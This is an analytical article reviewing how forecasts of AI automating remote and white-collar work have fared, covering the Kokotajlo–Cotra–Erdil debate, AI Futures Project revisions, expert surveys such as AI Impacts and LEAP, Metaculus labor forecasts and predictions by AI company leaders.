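The scenario was a thought experiment, but it has held up fairly well. In a 2026 comment on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, although AI still lacked true continual learning. He later agreed that it was somewhere between stages 3 and 4. Another comment in the same exchange suggested that the stages fit reality if every interval between them is 1.7 times as long, which would put stage 4 in late 2026. The personal agents Dots and Muse match much of the description of stage 4. The same adjustment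 would put stage 5 in about September 2027 and stage 6 in about July 2028.

None of the three seems to have become as confident as the table shows they expected to be at stage 4. In mid-2025, the end of 2027 was a little over two years away. Two years from now is the end of 2028, and Kokotajlo's latest forecast gives only slightly more than a 50% chance that AI will match top experts by then, far below the 90% he had expected to give. Erdil also didn't think the chance of superintelligence within a few years was anywhere near 30%, and suspected that he had imagined something more impressive when he gave that number.

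### Testing the disagreements

Erdil's forecast for the next decade was clearly too slow. He thought one AI company might earn about $30 billion a year by 2033, but the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026. He also guessed that AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years. In July 2026, less than three years later, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies had scored 100%.

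He also expected the AI systems of 2030 to be unable to do a 2023 engineer's job. He thought they might lose coherence in long chains of reasoning, fail to debug complicated code or have poor instincts about which research to pursue. Agents have already overcome much of the first two problems. They complete about half of METR's week-long tasks, and GPT-6 could write and debug a whole tax program. Poor research judgment is still a weakness, as Epoch AI found when it asked agents to invent a training method.

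After the debate, Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on another test over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had many ideas for experiments on AI models. The test was whether AI assistants could do the engineering if he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. According to *AI Timelines*, he thought this would probably work within four years, while Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within 15. Nobody appears to have announced a result, but given what coding agents can now do, Kokotajlo's forecast has probably come true a year before his deadline. GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment at Epoch AI is only weak evidence against this, because its worst mistake was in interpreting the results, which Kokotajlo would have done himself.

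Cotra's account of how AI would improve has held up best. Agents have become useful largely because companies trained them on particular kinds of work, while learning from experience remains weak. Her dates were probably too late, though. She had funded tests of tasks that take experts from 15 minutes to a few hours, and expected agents to master them in two to three years. By early 2025 they seemed likely to take only 1 to 1.5 years. She moved her forecast close to that of Ryan Greenblatt, who was about halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's on a multiplicative scale:

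√(4 × 13) ≈ 7.2 years

Counted from the debate, that is early 2031.

Her timelines were longer than Kokotajlo's because the agents she had expected, which could book flights and shop, still didn't exist. She wrote that her timelines would have matched his if she had seen both fast benchmark progress and working assistants. Such assistants have now arrived, about two years later than she expected. Their absence in 2024 was a reason for doubt, but it turned out to be weak evidence about progress in coding, where companies had put most of their effort.

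Another objection was that AI can't automate a job if it costs far more than the worker. One reader of the debate estimated that a model that cost 300 times as much as GPT-4 to train would also cost 300 times as much to run, or about $200 an hour. Kokotajlo thought $15 an hour was more realistic, because companies would spend much of the extra computing power on more training data instead of a larger model. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $45 per hour of human work and GPT-5.5 about $16. These figures measure something slightly different, but they are much closer to Kokotajlo's estimate. For well-paid work, mistakes now matter more than the cost of running the agent.

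It is too early to grade the 2027 forecasts, but we can calculate their Brier scores for either outcome (lower is better). If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's initial 50% scores 0.25, Cotra's 20% scores 0.04 and Erdil's 6% scores 0.004. If it does, they score 0.25, 0.64 and 0.88. Kokotajlo now puts the chance at 23% for a demanding definition of AGI. If that is right, Cotra has the best expected score, at 0.18, followed by Erdil at 0.21 and Kokotajlo at 0.25.

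### *AI 2027* and later forecasts

*AI 2027* made Kokotajlo's early dates famous. He, Eli Lifland and their co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people to write a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its dates were close to what Kokotajlo's median had been when the team began writing.

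When they published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but they still considered 2027 the most likely single year. A forecaster can give 2027 a higher chance than any other year and still think that AGI will probably come later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes The Guardian and others for comparing the old most likely year with a new median, which made the team's change of mind look bigger than it was.

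Since December 2025 the team has forecast two milestones that are easy to confuse:

- An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The expert milestone is closer to the 2023 question about remote jobs, and Kokotajlo's forecasting history treats the two as the same. But the expert milestone is somewhat harder to reach, because most remote jobs don't require the abilities of a top expert, so an AI that could replace 99% of remote workers might arrive a little earlier.

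| Forecast | Kokotajlo, coder | Lifland, coder | Kokotajlo, expert | Lifland, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Not given | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | About October 2027 | Little changed | November 2028 | Little changed |

Lifland's 2030 date is for a slightly stronger version of the coder. Kokotajlo's October 2027 date comes from the method he weighted most heavily, and his other methods gave similar dates.

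In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland were two years apart on when AI would replace programmers and four years apart on when it would match top experts. Kokotajlo expected AI to take about a year to get from the first milestone to the second, and Lifland expected about three. Much of their disagreement about remote work is therefore about what happens after AI has automated coding, and faster progress in coding can't resolve that part.

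### Why the dates moved

Both men began to lengthen their forecasts before the new model existed. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, partly because making models bigger was no longer improving them as quickly. The argument that convinced him came from Lifland and a colleague, who had studied the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July, after the team corrected errors in its original model. An outside critic had found some of the mistakes and received a $500 bounty.

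The December 2025 model relied on METR's time horizons to predict when coding would be automated, but the forecasters adjusted its results substantially. Lifland put the coder milestone about 1.5 years later than the model's date because he suspected that the model left out some obstacles. He put the expert milestone about 1.5 years earlier because the model left out possible AI speedups to chip design and the wider economy. His adjustments cut the gap between the two milestones from about six years to about three.

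AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the main reasons for moving the dates earlier. METR had released a better set of tasks, and new models had done well on them. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the bar for an Automated Coder from an 80% time horizon of three years to one year.

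His two changes account for roughly the whole shift. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens any wait by 27%, which takes about 12 months off the nearly four years between January 2026 and late 2029. Lowering the bar from three years to one removes

log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings

or about six months. Together they come to about 18 months, close to the actual change. The calculation is rough, because the team's model assumes that the doublings speed up. But it suggests that about a third of the change came from a new judgment about what AI would need to be able to do, and not from faster measured progress.

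### Forecasting from coding speed

Time horizons have an obvious problem as a forecasting tool, since nobody knows how long a horizon AI needs before a company could do without its programmers. In August 2026 the team added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

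months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a needed uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These estimates give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which ends in May 2028. The full version of the method gives an earlier date, October 2027, because it includes AI speeding up its own improvement.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, and people measure that very differently:

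| Current uplift | Basis | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which METR thinks is biased downward | Spring 2030 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research work | Summer 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic employees' average estimate in April 2026 | September 2027 |

Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. If their bias stays constant, it affects the starting point more than the growth rate, but changing the starting point alone can move the date by two and a half years.

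A reader of the AI Futures Project blog raised the more basic objection that AI could make programmers much faster and still be unable to work without them. At present, a programmer typically plans a component and hands it to the AI. To replace that programmer, an AI would have to take a manager's vague request and decide what to build. The team replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so a growing speed-up is a fair measure of how close it is to doing all of it. This is plausible for code, where AI already handles increasingly large pieces. It is less convincing for the remote jobs in the 2023 question, where doing the whole job often includes noticing what needs to be done without being asked.

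The team also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that revenue, coding uplift and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date for the coder. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the assumptions behind each method and already had a date in mind. The team admits this could have influenced the choices, though its members tried not to look at the results first. Readers also pointed out that pilot projects and generous financing can raise revenue even if AI isn't getting much closer to working alone.

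As another check, the team calculated that Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events kept moving at 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*. This led Kokotajlo to move his date one month earlier. His uplift forecast still runs from November 2026 (10%) to May 2031 (90%). A third member of the team gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. In 2023 Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would delay it by no more than a year. If they delay it by more than a year, the August forecasts can't be wrong about the actual arrival date, because they no longer predict it.

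### How other forecasters compare

The forecasting company FutureSearch has tracked how 15 sets of forecasts changed between 2023 and April 2026. Its *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) defines the forecast event as AI being able to do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch acknowledges that applying this definition to some of the forecasters is "a bit of a stretch".

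Stretching the definitions this way can make a large difference. "Most" cognitive labor is much less than 99% of remote jobs, but doing that labor better, faster and more cheaply than people is a higher standard than replacing workers at acceptable quality. The definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires still higher quality and leaves out cost. The tracker also rounds the time of each forecast to one of four points. For both reasons, it is more useful for seeing which way each person's forecast moved than for comparing dates between people.

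Most forecasters moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and early 2025, though Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch AI, was one exception. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

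Besiroglu and Erdil are at the late end of the group. In early 2025 Erdil shortened his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30, or around 2055. He accepted that AI had become more useful than he expected, but said that progress in staying coherent over long tasks was merely on trend. That reason has since weakened, as the 50% time horizon grew from about 40 minutes when readers discussed his new date to about a work week by November 2026.

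Erdil also gives a late date because he doubts that better software alone can greatly speed up AI research, and because he expects agents to keep struggling with things that people find easy. OSWorld 2.0 gives the second reason some support, since agents had trouble with many of its short tasks. But these weaknesses would have to persist for decades to justify 2055, and agents improved on the benchmark within months. His date now looks much too late as a median, though it is still possible.

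Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, uses a definition closer to remote work. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. *My AI Opinions* distinguishes this from wide use of AI, which he expects to take so long that superhuman AI will probably arrive first. Erdil made a similar point in 2023. Even if companies could use perfect digital copies of productive people, he expected the copies to take a few years, and perhaps a decade, to transform the economy.

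### Moving out in 2025 and back in 2026

A forecaster's probability for an event today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now. Forecasters can still change their minds, but they shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. FutureSearch's author admits to breaking this rule by having a good idea of which way the next update will go.

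Kokotajlo's and Lifland's older forecasts suggest that they were too slow to change their minds. Both kept revising in the same direction, as forecasters do when they repeatedly take in only part of the evidence. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland moved his forecast earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. He initially discounted short timelines because he thought that people who worked on AI safety were biased toward them.

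The reversal since then looks more like overreaction. Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes how early forecasts spread through the AI world after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and how opinion swung even further the other way in the second half of 2025. Kokotajlo's median for the expert milestone went from 2028 to December 2030 and back to November 2028, so in hindsight he could have ignored nearly everything that happened in between.

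But he didn't have hindsight, and he had some good reasons to change his forecast. Events in 2025 moved more slowly than in the scenario, and the original model had errors. In 2026 the measured time horizons grew faster than he had assumed. Forecasters who watch the same few measurements also naturally tend to revise in the same direction, so it doesn't prove they were following a fashion that so many did so at once.

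The revisions were also small compared with the uncertainty. Kokotajlo's expert date moved by about two and a half years in one direction and two in the other, while his 80% range for the easier coder milestone, on the uplift method alone, is four and a half years wide. Forecasters often can't state their own views much more precisely than that. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then examined his numbers more closely and decided he was near Lifland on both milestones.

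According to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, another year of evidence should reduce the uncertainty on average, but could increase it if the forecast dates move later, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

The most likely mistake in the 2025 revisions was giving too much weight to a few disappointing months. The 2026 revisions could be giving too much weight to a few encouraging ones, but METR estimated in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the four months Kokotajlo assumed in April. That supports his earlier date for automated coding, but it supports his date for remote work much less, because none of the latest models met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task.

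## What large surveys of experts have predicted

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had studied AI forecasting for years before their debate, but most AI researchers have not. In the largest survey of AI researchers, only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines might outperform people at every task. Such surveys show what a whole field believes, including people with no public forecast to defend, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

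### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The group emailed people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. Of about 18,500 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The survey took about 16 minutes and paid $50. The invitation described the topic only vaguely, so that people with strong views would not be more likely to take part.

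For each milestone, half of the respondents gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being possible. The other half gave its chance of being possible within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, which gave them that person's probability for every year. They then averaged the probabilities for each year t across all n respondents:

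P(t) = (P₁(t) + P₂(t) + … + Pₙ(t)) ÷ n

The survey's 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Averaging the dates would not have worked, because some people answered "never" and the researchers entered that as 100 million years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was therefore about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

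### Why 2047 and 2116 don't fit together

Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were to consider only what was possible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore work where it matters that the worker is human, such as jury service. As a group, respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

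These dates should be close together, because an occupation is either a set of tasks or one large, complicated task. Combining the tasks into a job might take a few extra years, but it should not take another 69 years once machines are better at every task.

The method of combining answers didn't create the gap, because it is already there in the median answers:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
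|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the people who forecast tasks had instructions to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others may have allowed for wars or other disasters. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the curves, the average chance for 2051 is 20% for occupations and slightly over 50% for tasks. If disruption were the whole explanation, the chance that it had prevented automation by 2051 would have to be at least

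1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 60%

The same calculation for 2110, when the averages are 50% and 80%, gives about 38%. A temporary disruption could explain why the figure falls over time, but it seems unlikely that AI researchers thought science had a 60% chance of a major setback within 28 years.

The other difference is that respondents who forecast occupations first considered four particular jobs, then named one they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. But in Grace and colleagues' results, the dates for two of the four jobs, surgeon and AI researcher, were already later than the date for automating every task. Respondents gave those dates before naming one of the last jobs, so having to name one can't explain the whole gap.

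The most likely explanation for the gap between 2047 and 2116 is that "every task" makes people think of machine ability in general, while "surgeon" makes them think of a person with patients, colleagues and responsibilities. Nobody seems to have tested this by swapping the order of the questions or giving both groups the same instructions. Until someone does, neither date deserves much confidence. Even the forecast for tasks alone changed from 17 years to 34 depending on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities.

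Both dates are also a poor guide to remote work because they include physical jobs. If robots improve more slowly than software, remote jobs will become automatable earlier. Many respondents would probably have disagreed, since the occupations they named as among the last to be automated were most often in computing or mathematics, the category that includes AI researchers.

### How far the dates moved in a year

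AI Impacts had asked the same questions in 2016 and in the summer of 2022:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for tasks moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were little more than a year apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered four more venues than the 2022 survey, but that doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the two original conferences gave almost the same answers as the full group.

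The 48-year change for occupations is less certain because only 202 people answered that question in 2022. Grace and colleagues estimate that the typical answer among people who gave years rather than probabilities moved by about 38 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 62.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' ideas about the distant future more than about the next few years.

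### Scoring the survey on computer work

The 2023 survey also covered 39 specific tasks, some of them close to remote work. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded AI labs would need less than a year to build a system that could do it. A demonstration therefore gives only the latest date by which the task became feasible, because it may have been feasible up to a year earlier.

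| Task, with no human help | Survey's 50% date | Probable date achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | 2025 or early 2026 |
| Fine-tune an open language model to improve its score on a benchmark | By 2028 | 2026 at the latest |
| Find and fix a security flaw in a widely used open-source project | By 2033 | 2026 at the latest |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | After 2033 | Unclear |
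| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2040s or early 2050s | 2026 |

Nobody appears to have published a dated test of the payment site, so the date when AI could first build it is an estimate. The AI would have to build the visible pages, the software behind them and a secure connection to a payment service. Claude Code built a working website in Anson Ho's test in early 2026, and METR's 50% time horizon for software was about 12 hours by March. A simple payment site probably takes a person no longer than that. A lab could probably have managed it in 2025 by training a model specifically for the job.

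Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further. This is much easier than inventing a new training method, at which agents had limited success in Epoch AI's test. The evidence on security comes from Anthropic, which announced in October 2026 that Claude had fixed bugs it found in some of 123 open-source libraries. It isn't clear how many of those libraries have the 100,000 users the survey requires. In mathematics, the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that a model at Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades.

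The research paper is harder to judge. Agents can run experiments and write up the results, but in Epoch AI's tests they still had trouble designing experiments and picking out the key findings.

If the respondents' median dates had been accurate, about half of the tasks would have arrived late. Four of these five arrived early, the mathematics task by about two decades. Five tasks are a small sample, and the list leaves out physical tasks such as folding laundry and wiring a house. Still, researchers who were this far off about mathematics were probably also too cautious about the mental part of "every task", so 2047 is likely too late for remote work.

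### The 2022 forecasting tournament

AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held a four-month tournament that compared 89 experts with 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The experts specialized in AI, in other catastrophic risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, or in catastrophic risks generally. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and could win prizes for persuasive explanations.

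Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the results for "advanced AI". This meant a single system that could do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who were trying to expose it
- answer questions well across many expert fields
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play

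The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2097. Only nine of the experts who answered specialized in AI, and their median was also 2046.

The superforecasters may have given a late date partly because the tournament closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Today's best models can easily meet the two requirements about expert questions and programming. The other two are harder to judge, but a superforecaster who gave only a 5% chance that AI would meet all four before 2035 would probably give a much higher chance now.

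None of the four requirements involves doing a job, but a survey after the tournament asked about AI cheap and capable enough to fully replace human labor, or AI that would transform the economy as much. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and experts gave it 25%. The superforecasters' answer is hard to reconcile with their other forecasts. In the tournament, they had given a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that human-level AI existed, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. In the later survey, about 26% of them gave AI that could replace human labor at least even odds by 2070, but 38% agreed that human-level AI would arise within 50 years.

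Hadshar acknowledges that a good record on one-year questions about elections doesn't prove that someone can forecast AI in 2060. The tournament is better evidence that careful forecasters also give inconsistent answers when the wording of a question changes.

### Newer surveys about office work

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts in August and September. They were computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and researchers at policy think tanks.

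According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, LEAP's experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030, up from about 4% in 2025. This forecast is about how much people use AI at work, not how much of their work is automated. If every bookkeeper used AI all day and checked everything it did, all of their hours would count as assisted, even though AI would not be doing the job end to end.

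Experts surveyed by LEAP predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario for AI progress in 2030. This is LEAP's most widely quoted result, but it has been quoted as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, an error pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would have answered 23%, even if they saw no chance that most of the panel would choose it. The institute has since corrected its wording, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

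The experts also gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 (AIgazine, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*). There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) puts the chance at 60% by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI's help in November 2026. The 20% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.64, which is poor, though this is only one question.

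A later survey by the institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), did ask for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public answered it. They took about eight hours on average, so their answers were probably more considered than those to AI Impacts' 16-minute survey. But only 3% of the experts the researchers contacted finished it.

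The respondents chose among three descriptions of AI in 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| Scenario | Remote work that AI could do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a day | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47% | 42% | 41% |
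| Rapid | Better than all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers | 14% | 13% | 18% |

The slow scenario already looks too slow for software, because recent models complete about half of METR's week-long tasks. But respondents had to judge each scenario as a whole, including its predictions about robots and scientific research. The rapid scenario, for example, requires robots that can help in any home or factory, so the 13–18% chance they gave it is probably lower than the chance they would have given if it had covered only remote office work.

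Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expected white-collar jobs to stay near their 2025 share of 20.4% of the labor force, at about 21% in 2030 and 20% in 2050. Superforecasters expected the share to fall to 16% by 2050, and AI experts expected 18%. The economists' most common argument was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how soon such AI would arrive.

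### Metaculus on white-collar jobs

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts of US employment in particular occupations. Anyone can take part, and five paid forecasters with strong records have to explain their reasoning. The published forecast is a median that gives recent predictions more weight. On December 5, 2026, Metaculus gave these changes in employment from 2025:

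| Occupation | By 2030 | By 2035 | Middle half of the 2035 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −7% | −10% | −32% to +5% |
| Financial specialists | −3% | −10% | −27% to +4% |
| Services sales representatives | −2% | −9% | −27% to +3% |
| Designers | −5% | −8% | −26% to +6% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −1% | −5% | −19% to +8% |
| Registered nurses | +8% | +12% | +1% to +29% |

The forecasters expect small declines in jobs that people can do on a computer, and growth in nursing. A 10% fall in software jobs could happen if AI can do all of the work but spreads slowly, or if it can do only part of the work. One forecaster gives the example of people who processed photographic film. Their technology was nearly obsolete by 2010, but half of the jobs took another five years to disappear.

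To estimate how much of the expected change comes from AI, Metaculus also asked what would happen if progress on AI benchmarks stopped. In that case, forecasters expect total US employment to be 0.7% higher in 2035 than in 2025, compared with 2.2% lower in the main forecast. The difference of about three percentage points is a rough estimate of AI's expected effect, because different people answered the two questions.

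Another Metaculus question, about when general AI will arrive, is closer to a forecast of what AI could do. Its median answer moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues.

### What an average hides

Suppose half of a group is certain that every occupation will be automatable by 2080, and the other half is certain that this won't happen before 2200. The group's average probability that it will have happened by any given year between those dates is 50%, although nobody in the group thinks the chance is 50%.

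Adamczewski found that the answers about occupations for 2080 and 2100 formed two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The date of 2116 is therefore more a point between two groups than a description of what a typical researcher believes.

He prefers to combine the task and occupation questions and take the median probability for each year, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of the experts gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. The narrow band around the average in AI Impacts' charts shows how precisely the researchers measured the average, not how much the experts agreed. It narrows as more people answer, however much they disagree.

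Individual experts are often unsure too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. More discussion doesn't always reduce disagreement. During the 2022 tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, but the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%.

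Other people leave out most of this when they quote the results. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave the date for tasks, and only one of those also mentioned that the date for occupations was about 70 years later. The other 13 gave neither date.

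## Company leaders' forecasts for white-collar work

Most people in these surveys expected office jobs to change slowly, but the heads of three AI businesses have given much earlier dates: Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft's AI division, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. None of them gave a probability for the forecasts below, and some of their statements mix what AI could do with what would happen to jobs.

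| Forecast | Made | Due | Capability or adoption | Later statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman: AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks | February 2026 | February to August 2027 | Both | June 2026: he meant tasks, not jobs |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" will emerge | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Capability | A co-founder confirmed it in September 2025 |
| Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2025 | By May 2030 at the latest | Adoption | May 2026: people may do more of what remains |
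| Altman: the first agents may join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Adoption | May 2026: he had expected more job losses by then |

### Suleyman's 12 to 18 months

Suleyman told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would reach "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks", according to Fortune (2026). He added that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". The first statement is about capability, but the second sounds like a forecast of what firms will be doing by August 2027.

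The capability forecast could come true if the standard is low. In the MIT study of text-based tasks, AI's work was already minimally sufficient about 65% of the time in 2025. The adoption forecast is almost certainly wrong, since experts in the LEAP survey expected AI merely to assist with 8% of US work hours in 2027.

Suleyman softened his forecast in June in *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, an interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder. He said he had been talking about tasks such as sending an email or preparing slides, and that a role can survive when AI takes over many of its tasks. The interviewer objected that the original sentence was about white-collar work as a whole. Suleyman's defense is literally correct, because he did say "tasks", but a lawyer whose tasks AI mostly does would have a very different job. Suleyman accepted that AI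 would eventually automate more and more jobs, whether that took a few years or 20, and he never withdrew his forecast of 12 to 18 months for tasks.

Suleyman's main reason was that the computing power used to train AI has grown about a trillionfold in 15 years, and each tenfold increase has brought a fairly predictable gain on benchmarks. He expected the next few increases to let AI match people on many more tasks, as had recently happened with coding. The interviewer replied that a computer can check code by running it, while a lawyer may learn of a mistake from a judge. Suleyman answered that conversation has no automatic check either, yet AI had become good at it. He also said that his AI assistant's daily summary of emails and meetings was better than his chief of staff's. That is one user's opinion about a fairly easy task, and the benchmark trend doesn't show when AI could do legal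 work.

### Altman's agents in the workforce

In *Reflections*, a blog post from January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The word "may" made the forecast hard to prove wrong, but it was narrowly right about programming. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 most people found agents too unreliable to use, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop". Two months later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Karpathy compared them to a powerful alien tool. Few companies outside software could have noticed a change in their output by the end of 2025.

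In May 2026 Altman told an audience at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off" (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*). He was correcting his view of how quickly employers would respond to AI, not of how quickly AI would improve.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

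Anthropic's forecast is more ambitious and better defined. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected powerful AI to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". This AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could use everything available to a person working remotely, including a mouse and keyboard. It would work alone for days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed, and millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

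In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt worked out what this would mean in practice. He concluded that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help
- do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though limited computing power might prevent it from doing them all at once

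The last of these is close to the 2023 question about remote jobs. Greenblatt proposed to call the forecast wrong if AI clearly still lacked these abilities at the start of July 2027.

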